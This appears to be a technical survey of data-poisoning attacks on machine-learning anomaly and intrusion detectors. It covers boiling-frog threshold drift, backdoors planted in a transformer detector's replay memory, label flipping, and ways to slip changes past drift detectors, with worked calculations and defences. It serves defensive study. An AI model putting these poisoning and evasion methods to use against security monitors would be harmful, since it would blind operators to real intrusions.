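In *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination*, Madani and Vlajic (2018) compared an autoencoder with PCA on network data. They trained the autoencoder on 812,814 harmless records from NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of KDD Cup '99, and tested it on 29,378 attacks and 47,911 harmless records. Their conference slides describe a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and one of 10. After each batch of new records, the detector added those it had classified as normal with high confidence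 to its training data and retrained before the next batch.

The autoencoder was more than 15% more accurate than PCA. Its detection rate also stayed more stable as training continued, and contamination of its training data remained just under 2%. The low contamination partly explains these results, because a more accurate detector misses fewer attacks and so trains on fewer of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the two methods would compare if trained on the same contaminated data. It also used existing malicious records rather than attacks designed to shift the detector, and the PCA version did not use robust statistics.

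In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Madani and colleagues compared detectors on equally contaminated data. They added recorded attacks directly to the SWaT training data, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the clean data, and tested each detector after one round of training. They set the alarm thresholds using clean, labelled data, so the attacker could not influence the thresholds.

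| Detector | F1 on clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| LSTM autoencoder, which models sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | 0.876 | 0.660 |

This reverses the 2018 ranking. The autoencoder was still better than PCA on clean data, but it lost far more accuracy when attacks entered its training data. The LSTM autoencoder lost half its score with only 1% contamination. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) also studied attack data left by accident in training sets assumed to be harmless, and found that the performance of six deep-learning detectors degraded significantly.

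A likely reason is that a flexible network can learn to reproduce a small group of attacks without getting worse at reproducing normal data. PCA describes all the data with the same few directions, which a small share of attacks may not change. The attacks in this benchmark weren't designed to add variance, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding that chaff can defeat PCA. The two rankings are also compatible, because an autoencoder may be better at rejecting poisoned data but more vulnerable to any it accepts.

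Other recent experiments study different kinds of poisoning:

- Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted hidden backdoors by corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data. A backdoor is a pattern that makes the model misclassify any traffic containing it.
- *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* reports that reversing labels on 1% of a transformer's stored examples cut its accuracy from over 99% to under 1%.
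- *Online AutoML* (2026) tested models that update continuously, but these were decision-tree methods that learn from labelled examples.

These results show that small amounts of corrupted data can do great harm, but they provide little evidence about attacks in which each poison sample must get past an anomaly detector. Such attacks are harder still against detectors that process system logs, because there is no log message halfway between a normal one and a malicious one. An attacker using interpolation would need another way to build intermediate steps.

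### Network, physical constraints or weak attacks?

The network itself is the least convincing explanation for the resistance found in 2020. For a rough comparison, imagine a detector that stores the average signal over a cycle and raises an alarm when a reading differs from it by more than 0.2. With the same ten clean samples and unlimited memory, the formula for averaging detectors gives the minimum number of poison samples for the attacks on artificial waves in the 2021 paper:

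| Size and position of false reading | Averaging detector | Autoencoder, back-gradient optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, within the normal range | about 340 samples | 12 to 85 samples |
| 0.4, beyond the normal range | 19 samples | 14 to 123 samples |

The autoencoder was easier to poison than the averaging detector when the false reading stayed within the normal range, and usually harder when the reading fell outside it. Shifting the averaging detector far enough to accept the 0.9 attack would also make it raise alarms on normal readings, but the poisoned autoencoder accepted both the attack and normal readings. As with DBSCAN, an operator who suspends updates when false alarms increase would therefore get no warning of the poisoning.

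Physical constraints provide better protection, especially when the plant reacts to the poison. They stop an attacker from choosing each signal independently, and a false reading that hides the attack in one signal may expose it in another. This protection comes from the plant, so it should also help a PCA detector monitoring the same signals. It would be much weaker for ordinary network traffic, where an extra request does not usually set off a chain of physical effects.

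The 2020 result is also partly due to weak attacks. Both algorithms build poison one sample at a time, without planning the whole sequence, and each sometimes failed where the other succeeded. In the 2021 SWaT tests, interpolation hid one attack at every sequence length, while back-gradient optimisation never hid it. In the 2022 paper, which used recordings from a water distribution testbed, back-gradient optimisation succeeded with sequences of 30 readings and interpolation failed. So an algorithm's failure to find effective poison doesn't prove that none exists. The attackers also controlled only one sensor, although Kravchik and colleagues note that a real attacker could often reach several related ones.

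## How do the retraining schedule and the choice of training data change the attack?

Without changing the type of detector, an operator can choose when the detector retrains, how much past data it uses and which observations it learns from. Some of these settings only slow an attacker down, while others determine whether the effect of poisoning has a limit.

### Fixed and refitted thresholds

Suppose harmless values have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the detector raises an alarm on any value more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold starts at 130. The attacker adds separate observations that make up a constant share ν of the training data. Their values are always exactly at the current threshold, so none of them raises an alarm. Each retraining uses only the data the detector has accepted since the previous one.

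If the operator refits only the mean and keeps the threshold 30 above it, an attacker who supplies 5% of the training data raises the threshold from 130 to 131.5 at the first retraining and eventually to about 131.6. The total rise of about 1.6 is the gap of 30 multiplied by ν/(1 − ν), the ceiling for averaging detectors.

If the operator refits the standard deviation too, each poison value raises the threshold by increasing both the mean and the spread. The same 5% share lifts the threshold to 136.7 at the first retraining, with a ceiling of about 142.4. An attack at 140 passes after three retrainings, whereas it would never pass if only the mean were refitted. At a 10% share, the threshold has no ceiling and reaches about 142, 152 and 160 in the first three retrainings.

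To see why, let *d* be the distance from the harmless mean to the threshold, measured in harmless standard deviations, and let *k* be the number of deviations at which the operator sets the alarm. With a share ν of the training data at *d*, the mean of the training data is ν*d* and its variance is (1 − ν)(1 + ν*d*²). The next threshold is therefore

*d*′ = ν*d* + *k*√[(1 − ν)(1 + ν*d*²)].

The threshold stops moving when *d*′ = *d*, which gives

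*d*² = *k*²/[1 − ν(1 + *k*²)].

The denominator of this fraction is zero when ν = 1/(1 + *k*²), which is 10% for *k* = 3. At or above this critical share, the threshold rises at every retraining and never settles.

The figures for this example, here and below, are original calculations, not published results. They assume that the attacker knows the threshold exactly and holds the same share of the accepted data in every round. They also assume that harmless data never change, that each training set is large enough for chance to be negligible, that the few harmless values above the threshold make no difference, and that the detector uses the ordinary mean and standard deviation. With the median and the scaled MAD instead, a 10% share would raise the threshold to about 136 at the first retraining and no further.

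The critical share falls as the threshold rises, from 20% for an alarm at two standard deviations to 5.9% at four and 3.8% at five. An operator who sets a higher threshold to reduce false alarms also lets the attacker send more extreme values, which add more variance.

As with DBSCAN, poisoning reduces false alarms, so suspending updates when false alarms increase gives no protection. At a threshold of 142.4, the false alarm rate falls from about one in 740 harmless values to about one in 90,000. The poison is easier to find in the accepted data. About one in 2,000 harmless values falls between 129 and 130, while an attacker with a 5% share puts one value in 20 there during the first round.

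A fixed threshold avoids the second effect but becomes inaccurate as data change. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this on image, text and document data. Detectors whose thresholds were set on the original training data to give a 10% false positive rate flagged 19.4% of ordinary test data.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* used thresholds set with clean data, and notes that its tests may therefore underestimate the harm when bad data are also used to set the threshold.

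### Retraining interval and window length

The formula for the critical share does not contain the retraining interval. Weekly or monthly retraining changes only how long the attack takes. The window length matters separately, because a detector can retrain every week on a month of data. With a 10% share, the example gives these thresholds:

| Schedule | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
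| Retrain weekly on the last week | 167 | 208 |
| Retrain weekly on the last four weeks | 147 | 171 |
| Retrain every four weeks on the last four weeks | 142 | 160 |

With a 5% share, the threshold approaches 142.4 under all three schedules.

Most of the delay comes from the longer window, since the clean data from before the attack take four weeks to leave it. Less frequent retraining adds to the delay because the attacker has to keep sending values at the old threshold until the model changes. Both settings increase the amount of poison the attacker must send and give others more time to discover the compromised machine. They also delay the detector's response to legitimate change.

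Operators often want short retraining intervals for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) points out that a detector with long gaps between updates can miss malware that circulates only briefly, while frequent updates waste resources if the data change slowly. As an alternative, it considers retraining when performance drops, which raises the problem of distinguishing attacks from drift.

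Frequent retraining can also protect against evasion. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) tested disguised attacks on three types of intrusion detector. The attacks reduced accuracy when the attacker knew the current model. One day after retraining, when the attacker's knowledge was a day out of date, all three detectors were again more than 90% accurate. But the retraining data contained none of the attacker's samples, so the experiment measured the benefit of frequent updates but not the risk of poisoning.

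No published study appears to vary the retraining interval while keeping the poisoning attack the same. Nelson varied how quickly the chaff grew but always retrained weekly. The timings in the table are therefore calculations that nobody has checked on live traffic.

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) treat time as the limit on the attacker, arguing that an attacker can often send more poison easily but cannot backdate it. Their defence trains one new model in each period, using only the most recent *n* periods of data, and takes a majority vote among the latest *k* models. An attacker who started τ periods ago can have affected only the last τ models, however much poison they sent. If an attack lasts τ periods and then stops, it can affect up to τ + *n* − 1 models, because each period's data goes into *n* models.

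Suppose nine monthly models, each trained on one month of data, vote on whether a value is an attack. If all nine clean models would flag it, an attacker needs at least five months of poisoning to change the result. In the example with a 10% share, the combined threshold would stay at 130 for four months, then rise to 142 in the fifth, 152 after ten months and 160 after fifteen. Voting therefore slows this attack fivefold but doesn't limit how high the threshold can eventually go, and the detector could take five months to accept a legitimate change. Wang and Feizi's benchmark uses 191,939 news headlines sorted into 41 categories, with monthly updates, so it does not show how well voting works for anomaly detectors.

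### Self-filtering

Without self-filtering, a small share of the data can raise the threshold sharply in a single retraining. If 1% of the training data in the example has the value 500, refitting the mean and standard deviation on all the data moves the threshold from 130 to about 227. A detector with self-filtering rejects those values because they lie far above 130. An attacker with a 1% share can then raise the threshold to at most about 131.6, by keeping its values at the threshold.

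At or above the critical share, self-filtering only delays the attack. Without the filter, an attacker with 10% of the data could get a value of 300 accepted after one retraining by sending that value repeatedly. With the filter, the attacker would have to send gradually higher values and would need about 44 retrainings.

The "chronic poisoning" attack in *BEBP* (2018) applies the boiling-frog method to intrusion detectors, using samples just on the normal side of the current model's boundary. The detectors' performance fell significantly after several rounds.

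Self-filtering can also discard legitimate new behaviour. If harmless values in the example suddenly rise to an average of 140, the detector flags 84% of them and retrains on the lowest 16%, which are unrepresentative. If the average jumps to 180, it rejects all but about one value in 3.5 million, which leaves almost no data for learning the new normal, so an operator would have to step in. Yet an attacker with a 10% share can get the value 180 accepted after seven retrainings, because the filter checks the size of each step but not the total shift.

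One remedy is to set a stricter limit for training than for alarms. If the detector trained only on values no more than two standard deviations above the mean, the critical share would rise to about 20%, even if the alarm limit stayed at three. But training would at first also exclude the highest 2% or so of harmless values, which would lower the estimated mean and standard deviation and so cause more false alarms.

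Another option is to always use the original model to filter the training data, while a newer model raises the alarms. In the example, no poison above 130 could then enter the training data. With a 10% share of poison, the threshold would rise to about 142 at the first retraining and stay there, because later rounds would contain the same poison. However, the filter would also exclude legitimate values above 130, so the detector could never learn from them.

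### Replay of stored examples

A model that learns only from recent data can lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Continual-learning systems try to prevent this with replay, which stores some past examples and mixes them into each update. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) uses replay to detect attacks on optical fibres. The detector updates after every 100 measurements. If its accuracy on a batch falls below a set level, such as 90%, it replaces some harmless measurements with stored attacks until attacks make up half the batch. This reduced the time needed to adapt by 37%.

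Replay can help or hurt an attacker, depending on when the replayed data was collected. Suppose half of every training set in the example comes from a trusted store collected before the attack. An attacker who supplies 10% of the new data then supplies only 5% of the whole training set, which brings back the ceiling of 142.4. But if the store also takes in new data, it can preserve poison.

The most direct test of poisoned replay is in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. The researchers divided 1.1 million network records from CICIDS2017, a public intrusion dataset, into four stages. The first stage contained harmless traffic and one attack type, and each later stage introduced two new attack types. After each stage, the replay memory kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records from every class seen so far. The attacker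 could rewrite this memory but had no access to the model.

The accuracy collapse mentioned earlier occurred when the attacker gave every stored record a random wrong label. Accuracy fell to 0.53% with the smallest memory and was almost the same with the largest. The 1% in that result is the size of the memory, not the share of records corrupted.

The stage design explains much of the collapse. A model without memory had an accuracy of 0.52%, because it assigned almost everything to the two attack types in the final stage, which make up about 0.5% of the test data. Reversing the labels therefore reduced accuracy about as much as removing the memory. When harmless traffic appeared in every stage, as it would on a real network, the model without memory still had an accuracy of 77% at the end. The researchers did not test the poisoning in that setting.

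Their backdoor attack is harder to notice. They altered the timing measurements of some stored records and labelled those records harmless, so that the model would learn to accept attacks with the same timing pattern. An attacker could reproduce the pattern on a network by controlling the gaps between packets. Overall accuracy was 99.9% with the smallest memory and 97.8% with the largest. In six of nine measurements, the model classified between 95% and 100% of attacks with the pattern as harmless.

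The other three estimates ranged from 150% to 220%, which is impossible for a success rate. The researchers had taken the difference in errors between the poisoned model and a clean one and divided it by the number of records newly given the pattern. Chance differences between the models distorted the estimates when there were only 20 such records, and patterns left over from earlier stages were counted again. The experiment also used a single random seed, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the attacks clearly succeeded despite the high accuracy.

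These results show that overall accuracy is a poor check on whether stored data are intact. However, both attacks need write access to the memory. An attacker who can only send traffic would first have to get poisoned data past the detector or its labelling process, and the results do not show how much would be stored.

### Labels assigned by the model

Some detectors learn from examples of both harmless and malicious activity, so every new training example needs a label. To avoid the cost of human labelling, the system can use labels from the current model's confident decisions, known as pseudo-labels. Self-filtering is a simple version of this, in which the detector assumes that everything it did not flag is harmless. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, uses the term "self-poisoning" for the risk that changing data make the model's decisions less reliable and the resulting wrong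 labels lead to further errors.

Balachandran gives a mathematical account of when such errors take over. The detectors in the study keep a store of apparent outliers and compare new data with it. Let ρ be the fraction of the store that is actually ordinary data. In the experiments, the chance that the next addition was also a mistake followed a straight line, *a* + *b*ρ. If *b* is below 1, the fraction of mistakes settles where ρ = *a* + *b*ρ, at

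ρ = *a*/(1 − *b*), up to a maximum of 1.

When *b* is 0.95, the feedback multiplies the basic error rate *a* by 20. A basic rate of 1% eventually fills 20% of the store with mistakes, and a rate of 5% fills all of it. Balachandran measured values of *b* between 0.929 and 0.959 across 96 settings, and the basic error rates were high enough to fill the store completely.

The detectors that stored outliers degraded even without an attack. They added a fixed fraction of every batch to the store, so a batch with no outliers still contributed its most unusual ordinary points. When real outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, ordinary data soon made up more than 90% of the store. The detectors' AUC was on average 0.163 lower than that of versions that did not update. Detectors that stored apparently normal data instead lost only 0.026.

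Balachandran's solution checks each addition against a fixed set of ordinary data collected before deployment, so mistakes in the store cannot cause more mistakes. With this check, ordinary data never made up more than 11.1% of the store. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the outliers, but it only limits ordinary points wrongly stored as outliers, whereas a boiling-frog attacker wants an attack stored as normal. The experiments used no intrusion data, so the slopes for network detectors remain unknown.

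When the model labels its own training data, a poisoner can work quickly and with little risk of being noticed, because no person examines the data before the next update. Training only on labels assigned with high confidence forces the poisoner to take smaller steps, but it also excludes the unfamiliar harmless data that the model most needs to learn.

### Labels assigned by analysts

Analysts can catch malicious samples that the model has mislabelled, but chaff often does no harm by itself, so an analyst may correctly label it harmless and approve it for training. If the analyst in the earlier example approved the values at 500, those values would bypass the filter, and a 1% share would again move the threshold to 227 in one retraining.

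*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested an attack that works when all labels are correct. The attacker adds a pattern of features to harmless programs, and the retrained model learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker then adds the same pattern to malware. In the experiments, the attacker knew 10% of the original training data, and a drift detector chose the 500 most unusual new programs for analysts to inspect.

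On Windows programs, 100 poisoned samples made the classifier miss 87% to 100% of malware with a large pattern. The initial training set contained 22,306 programs. On Android programs, 500 to 4,000 poisoned samples gave success rates above 99%.

The same large pattern on Windows malware already fooled unpoisoned detectors in 96% to 100% of classifications, so the attack's success there came mostly from evasion rather than poisoning. Poisoning made more difference when the attacker could change only 50 Android features, where 4,000 poisoned samples raised success from about 72% to about 87%. These tests assumed that every sample added at retraining was poisoned, which favours the attacker.

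The drift detector was another obstacle, because analysts would block any malware among the 500 programs it sent them. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful overall. One drift detector's autoencoder had to distinguish the many poisoned programs from one another, which moved programs with the pattern further from ordinary harmless ones. Malware with the pattern then looked more unusual and was more likely to reach an analyst.

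The selection method also gives attackers some influence over what analysts see. In active learning, analysts label the examples the model is least certain about. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes an attack that places poisoned samples on the model's decision boundary so that the system selects them for labeling. The attack succeeds if analysts mislabel some of these samples, either by mistake or because an analyst is working with the attacker.

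## Can a system that adapts to drift tell an attacker from ordinary change?

Many systems retrain only when a statistical test detects a change in their data. Such a test does not show whether new customers or an attacker caused the change. If the attacker's traffic is similar enough to that of legitimate users, no analysis of the traffic alone can identify the cause, and the operator needs evidence from another source.

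### Kinds of drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, classify concept drift by how quickly it happens. Suppose legitimate traffic on the example server grows from 200 to 280 requests a minute. In sudden drift, the increase happens all at once, perhaps because a new service has opened. In incremental drift, traffic passes through the levels in between. In gradual drift, as they use the term, traffic switches between the two levels and is at 280 more and more often until it stays there. In recurring drift, an old pattern comes back, as weekend traffic does. A boiling-frog attack produces incremental drift.

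Virtual drift changes only how often each kind of input occurs, while real drift changes what an input means. After real drift, a count of 280 in one minute that once pointed to an attack may now be normal. A classifier can often ignore virtual drift because its decision rules still hold, but an anomaly detector usually can't. It learns which inputs are common, so it raises false alarms when harmless inputs that used to be rare become frequent.

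### How drift detectors work

Some drift detectors track how often a model makes mistakes, which requires labels. Others compare older data with newer data. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of readings between 0 and 1 and shortens it when their average changes:

1. Add the newest reading to the window.
2. Cut the window into an older part with *n*₀ readings and a newer part with *n*₁, and compare the two averages. Do this for every possible cut.
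3. If the averages differ by more than a limit ε at any cut, report a change and drop the oldest reading.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cut exceeds its limit.

The limit is

ε = √[ln(4*n*/δ)/(2*m*)], where *n* = *n*₀ + *n*₁ and *m* = 1/(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁).

The parameter δ controls how often ADWIN reports a change by chance. Suppose ADWIN records a 1 for every minute in which the example server receives more than 200 requests, and a 0 for every other minute. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 readings in each of the two parts of its window, ADWIN reports a change when the share of 1s differs between the parts by more than 11 percentage points. A lasting rise of six requests a minute is about enough, because it raises the share of 1s from 50% to 62%.

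A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, built one into OWAD, a system for updating neural-network anomaly detectors:

1. Score a set of old observations and a set of new ones with the current model. Convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1, according to its rank among the scores of normal data.
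2. Sort the scores into five bins. Let *P* be the proportion of old scores in each bin and *Q* the proportion of new ones.
3. Measure the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over the bins.
4. Mix all the scores together, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and measure the difference again. Do this 1,000 times.
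5. Count the random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,001. If the result, called the *p*-value, is below 0.05, report a shift.

With this cutoff, the test flags a shift in about 5% of checks even when nothing has changed. An operator who checks every week would see two or three of these false alarms a year.

### Can the traffic reveal who caused the change?

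Suppose traffic on the example server rises, either because of new customers or because of an attacker who sends requests just like theirs. A rule for recognising attackers has only the recorded traffic to go on. If both explanations produce the same records with the same probabilities, the rule will accuse an attacker equally often in both cases. More generally,

detection rate ≤ false accusation rate + *d*,

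where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two explanations give to any event in the record. If *d* is 0.1, a rule that wrongly accuses customers 1% of the time can catch at most 11% of attackers. A larger neural network can't improve on this limit, because it follows from the data and not from the method.

The argument is valid, but it applies only when the attacker imitates legitimate users almost perfectly, because small differences add up over a long attack. If observations are independent, *d* can be as large as the difference for a single observation multiplied by the number of observations. A difference of 0.001 limits *d* to 0.1 over 100 observations but sets no useful limit over 100,000.

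Imitating normal data well also slows the poisoning. Poison placed exactly at the threshold moves the model fastest but forms a noticeable cluster. An attacker can avoid the cluster by copying the whole range of normal values, but the model then moves more slowly.

An attacker only has to match legitimate traffic on what the detector measures, so coarse measurements make imitation easier. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) describe an extreme case called data nullification, an idea from Kantchelian and colleagues. The attacker knows the training data so well that malicious samples completely overlap with harmless ones. Retraining on the same features can't separate them, so the defender has to find new features. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend designing a system to prevent this, even if that makes ordinary evasion slightly easier.

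An attacker also relies on the change being one that legitimate users could plausibly have caused. Traffic that doubles in eight days is suspicious on a site that has never grown by more than 5% in a month. To distinguish real drift from attacks, Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes steadily more prominent, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. A patient attacker can violate that assumption by steadily increasing the amount of chaff.

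The argument also covers only the preparation for an attack. Chaff may consist entirely of harmless requests, but the attack that follows must do something harmful. A flood can still resemble a surge of real visitors. An exploit contains code that no legitimate user would send, but a detector may not measure the features that distinguish it from normal traffic.

### Information from outside the traffic

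The limit no longer applies if the operator has information that would differ between an attack and ordinary change, such as the source of the traffic. A rise in requests from 20 machines needs a different explanation from the same rise spread over thousands of established customers. However, an attacker with a large botnet (a network of hijacked computers) can also spread the chaff over many machines.

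Records of software updates and other planned changes can also help. Han and colleagues tested OWAD on logs from more than 20 devices at a large Chinese electricity company. On one device, the test detected a sudden shift around the ninth week, caused by a system update that changed the order in which the device started its services. On another, the shift came from changes in the number of users and in the use of a file-transfer service. This is good evidence that records can explain drift, but a matching date doesn't prove that the update caused all of it. An attacker who knows about a planned update could start sending chaff on the same day.

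Analysts' labels add information about individual observations. Han and colleagues consider them unavoidable, because a detector trained only on normal data can't distinguish harmless new behaviour from a real anomaly. But labels don't expose chaff that is harmless in itself.

An operator with several sites could also compare their traffic. A new version of a widely used application should change traffic at all the sites, while chaff sent to one site should affect only that site. This would work less well for local events, such as a sale in one country, or against an attacker who poisons every site at once. The idea is plausible, but none of the drift studies discussed here tests it.

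### Exploiting the decision to adapt

If a system retrains only when it detects drift, an attacker can try to keep the change too small to detect. Suppose the example server's operator compares each day's average count with the previous day's, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. Chance differences between days have a standard deviation of about 0.75 requests if the minutes are independent. An attacker who raises the rate by 0.5 requests a minute each day sets off the test on about 10% of days, twice the false alarm rate. At that pace, shifting the mean by 160 requests, as the eight-day attack did, would take 320 days and about 37 million chaff requests instead of one million.

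Comparing each day with a fixed day from before the attack would almost certainly reveal the change within ten days. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) use the same principle to choose stable features in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*. Their stability score combines the change at each step with the total change since the start, so that slow drift in one direction isn't mistaken for stability. But on the example server, comparing with a fixed day would also flag slow legitimate growth, and the operator would still have to find the cause.

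Some changes escape a drift detector however much data it has. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that a detector comparing two adjacent sliding windows of the same length misses every change that repeats with a period equal to that length. Each window contains one full cycle, so the two always look the same. If the first window is fixed instead, a repeating change must also match that window's average to stay hidden.

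They confirmed this on artificial streams of 1,000 points with sliding windows of 100, running each setup 500 times. When the data alternated with a matching period, the lowest *p*-value in the stream was between 0.27 and 0.39 in most runs with two sliding windows, far from significant. With a fixed reference window of 150 points, it was practically zero in at least 90% of runs. Combining detectors with different windows therefore helps, because a change goes undetected only if all of them miss it.

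Hinder and colleagues also put this blind spot to good use in a test for leaks in a water network, where one-day windows flagged weekends but one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. An attacker could hide regular bursts of traffic the same way. A boiling-frog attack is harder to hide completely, because it has to move the data somewhere new. The experiments did not include a model that learned from the hidden changes, so they show that drift can escape detection but not that it can poison a detector.

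### Triggering or preventing an update

An attacker may instead want the system to detect drift, because adaptation often gives recent data more weight. Suppose the example server's mean is calculated from whatever readings ADWIN keeps, starting with one day of clean data. The attacker adds 20 requests to every minute, which raises the share of minutes above 200 requests from 50% to 84%. By ADWIN's formula, after about 80 minutes it would typically have dropped all but about 80 of the clean readings. Half the readings in the window would then contain chaff, and the mean would have risen by about ten requests, compared with about one for a fixed one-day window. This is an original calculation, not a published result. It shows how a faster response to drift can also speed up poisoning.

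Many drift detectors work in two stages, which gives attackers another opportunity. When the first signs of change appear, the system starts storing recent data. If the change continues, it trains a new model on that data to replace the old one. An attacker who sets off the first stage therefore needs a large share of the traffic only while the system is storing data.

An attacker can also try to prevent an update, for example by causing enough false alarms to trigger a guard that suspends learning. Korycki and Krawczyk describe another method, in which the attacker sends contradictory data during a real change so that the system adapts slowly or not at all. They also warn that suspicious-looking data can use up the time and money available for labelling.

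In the electricity company's logs, false alarms on two devices rose from 45 and 68 in the first week to 1,678 and 3,103 in week 18 when the models were left unchanged. Updating the models in week 9 cut the week-18 figures to 154 and 98. The shifts were legitimate, and nobody was trying to block the update. These studies measure the damage from a stale model well, but they offer only an argument that an attacker could cause it deliberately.

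### Experiments on adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk tested how false data affects systems that adapt to drift. They used 12 data streams of one to ten million records each, including KDD intrusion data and traffic from infected household devices. Each system paired a drift detector with a decision tree that learned from labelled examples. In one attack, they gave random wrong labels to 5% to 25% of the records. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 records each to imitate a real change.

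One study compared five existing drift detectors with a new one based on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input. A change in the trend of the network's reconstruction errors signals drift. To resist poisoning, the new detector limits the influence of extreme records on training and uses a noise model that can switch off suspicious inputs.

With the existing drift detectors, accuracy in many cases fell close to random guessing as wrong labels became more common, and it was worse than random guessing under the heaviest pattern attacks. The new detector did not decline sharply under label errors, and it ranked first on every stream for both attacks. On the KDD data, it scored 0.76 for robustness against inserted patterns, compared with 0.35 to 0.47 for the others. The paper defines this score as the proportion of performance lost but treats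 higher values as better, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

A separate comparison used the same data and also included streams with few labels. Removing both protections in this comparison lowered the new detector's score from 0.72 to 0.26. Limiting extreme records helped more against wrong labels, and the noise model helped more against inserted patterns. These results suggest that the protections, and not just the neural network, produced the improvement.

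These results show that false data can seriously mislead adaptation, but they don't contradict the limit on telling attackers from legitimate users. The new detector could filter out the poison because it differed from real data in ways the network could learn. The researchers did not design the poison to imitate legitimate change or get past the new protections. They varied the amount of poison but not its timing, so they did not test how much an attacker gains by choosing the moment of an update. The systems also learned from labels, so wrong labels could harm them, a risk that doesn't apply to an anomaly detector trained on unlabelled traffic.

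Sethi and Kantardzic study a different kind of adversarial drift, in which attackers first probe a classifier and then change their malicious samples to evade it. They report that their system can detect this drift without labels and recover quickly, using labels for less than 6% of the data on average. However, they define adversarial drift as a change in malicious samples only, which excludes the harmless-looking chaff in a boiling-frog attack.

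### Adaptive intrusion detectors

OWAD updates a model when its two-sample test finds a shift. It then selects old observations that still fit the new distribution, and as few new ones as possible to represent what has changed. Analysts label the new observations and remove any anomalies, and the model trains on the rest. During training, OWAD limits how much the weights most important to still-valid old behaviour can change.

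Han and colleagues tested OWAD on ten years of network traffic, seven months of supercomputer logs and 58 days of login records. In one test on the supercomputer logs, it reduced false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. On the network data, labelling 10% of the new records, or 5,000 a year, was enough. At the electricity company, an operator needed about half an hour to examine roughly 200 log entries from one device.

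Human review would make it harder to slip obvious attacks into the training data. Harmless chaff could still get through review, and OWAD is likely to select it if it causes the shift. OWAD may also discard clean old observations because they do not fit the shifted distribution. Han and colleagues did not test this kind of attack and left resistance to attacks and wrong labels for future work.

DriftXpert, which Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, introduced, classifies traffic as harmless or malicious. Its first layers convert each record into a short list of numbers, and the drift detector groups these lists into clusters. For each cluster, it sets a radius equal to the average distance from the centre plus a chosen number of standard deviations. It then calculates

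outlier ratio = share of recent records outside the radius / share of historical records outside it.

The detector updates when the share of recent records outside a cluster's radius, divided by the share of older records outside it, exceeds a threshold. In traffic from a large company, 1,926 of 10,326 recent records in one cluster lay outside the radius, compared with 39 of 4,265 older ones. The resulting ratio of 20.4 is strong evidence of change but does not identify the cause. An attacker could also try to keep the ratio below the threshold by staying inside the radius.

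When DriftXpert detects drift, it trains on recent labelled data and needs no stored traffic. To preserve what it learned earlier, it keeps its internal representation close to the old model's, leaves the first layer unchanged and averages the old and new weights. On the company's recent traffic, the updated model detected 98.1% of attacks and accepted 99.2% of harmless records. On older traffic, it still detected 96.1% of attacks but accepted only 80.1% of harmless records, compared with 96.8% for a model trained on the older data.

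Working without stored traffic protects privacy and removes one place where poison could remain. But the old model's weights still influence the new one, so poison that has already changed them can carry over. Zha and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial drift from their threat model, although they consider attackers who disguise malicious traffic as ordinary change. Their results therefore measure adaptation to new traffic and new attacks, not resistance to an attacker who deliberately causes the drift.

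Other systems use different training data. A-NIDS, an earlier system by Zha and colleagues, mixes recent traffic with artificial examples of past traffic from a neural network. SSF selects representative new records and discards outdated ones. INSOMNIA, by Andresini and colleagues, labels new data automatically, which Zha and colleagues warn can lead to self-poisoning.

Michel and colleagues try to reduce the need for updates by choosing features that change little over time, such as measures of which machines communicate. On UGR16, a public network dataset, a model using these stable features scored 0.60 for retained performance in the last test period, compared with 0.38 for a model using basic traffic measurements. Fewer updates would give an attacker fewer chances to poison the model, if the attacker cannot easily change those features.

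## What safeguards can be placed around the learning algorithm?

An operator who cannot tell an attack from ordinary changes in the data can still control which data the detector learns from and which models are deployed. These controls leave the learning algorithm unchanged, so they can be used with an averaging detector, a PCA detector or a neural network.

### Voting among time slices

An attack usually appears in only a short stretch of the training data. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), use this to clean the data:

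1. Divide the recorded traffic into slices of a few hours and train a small model on each.
2. Score every packet in the training data with all the small models.
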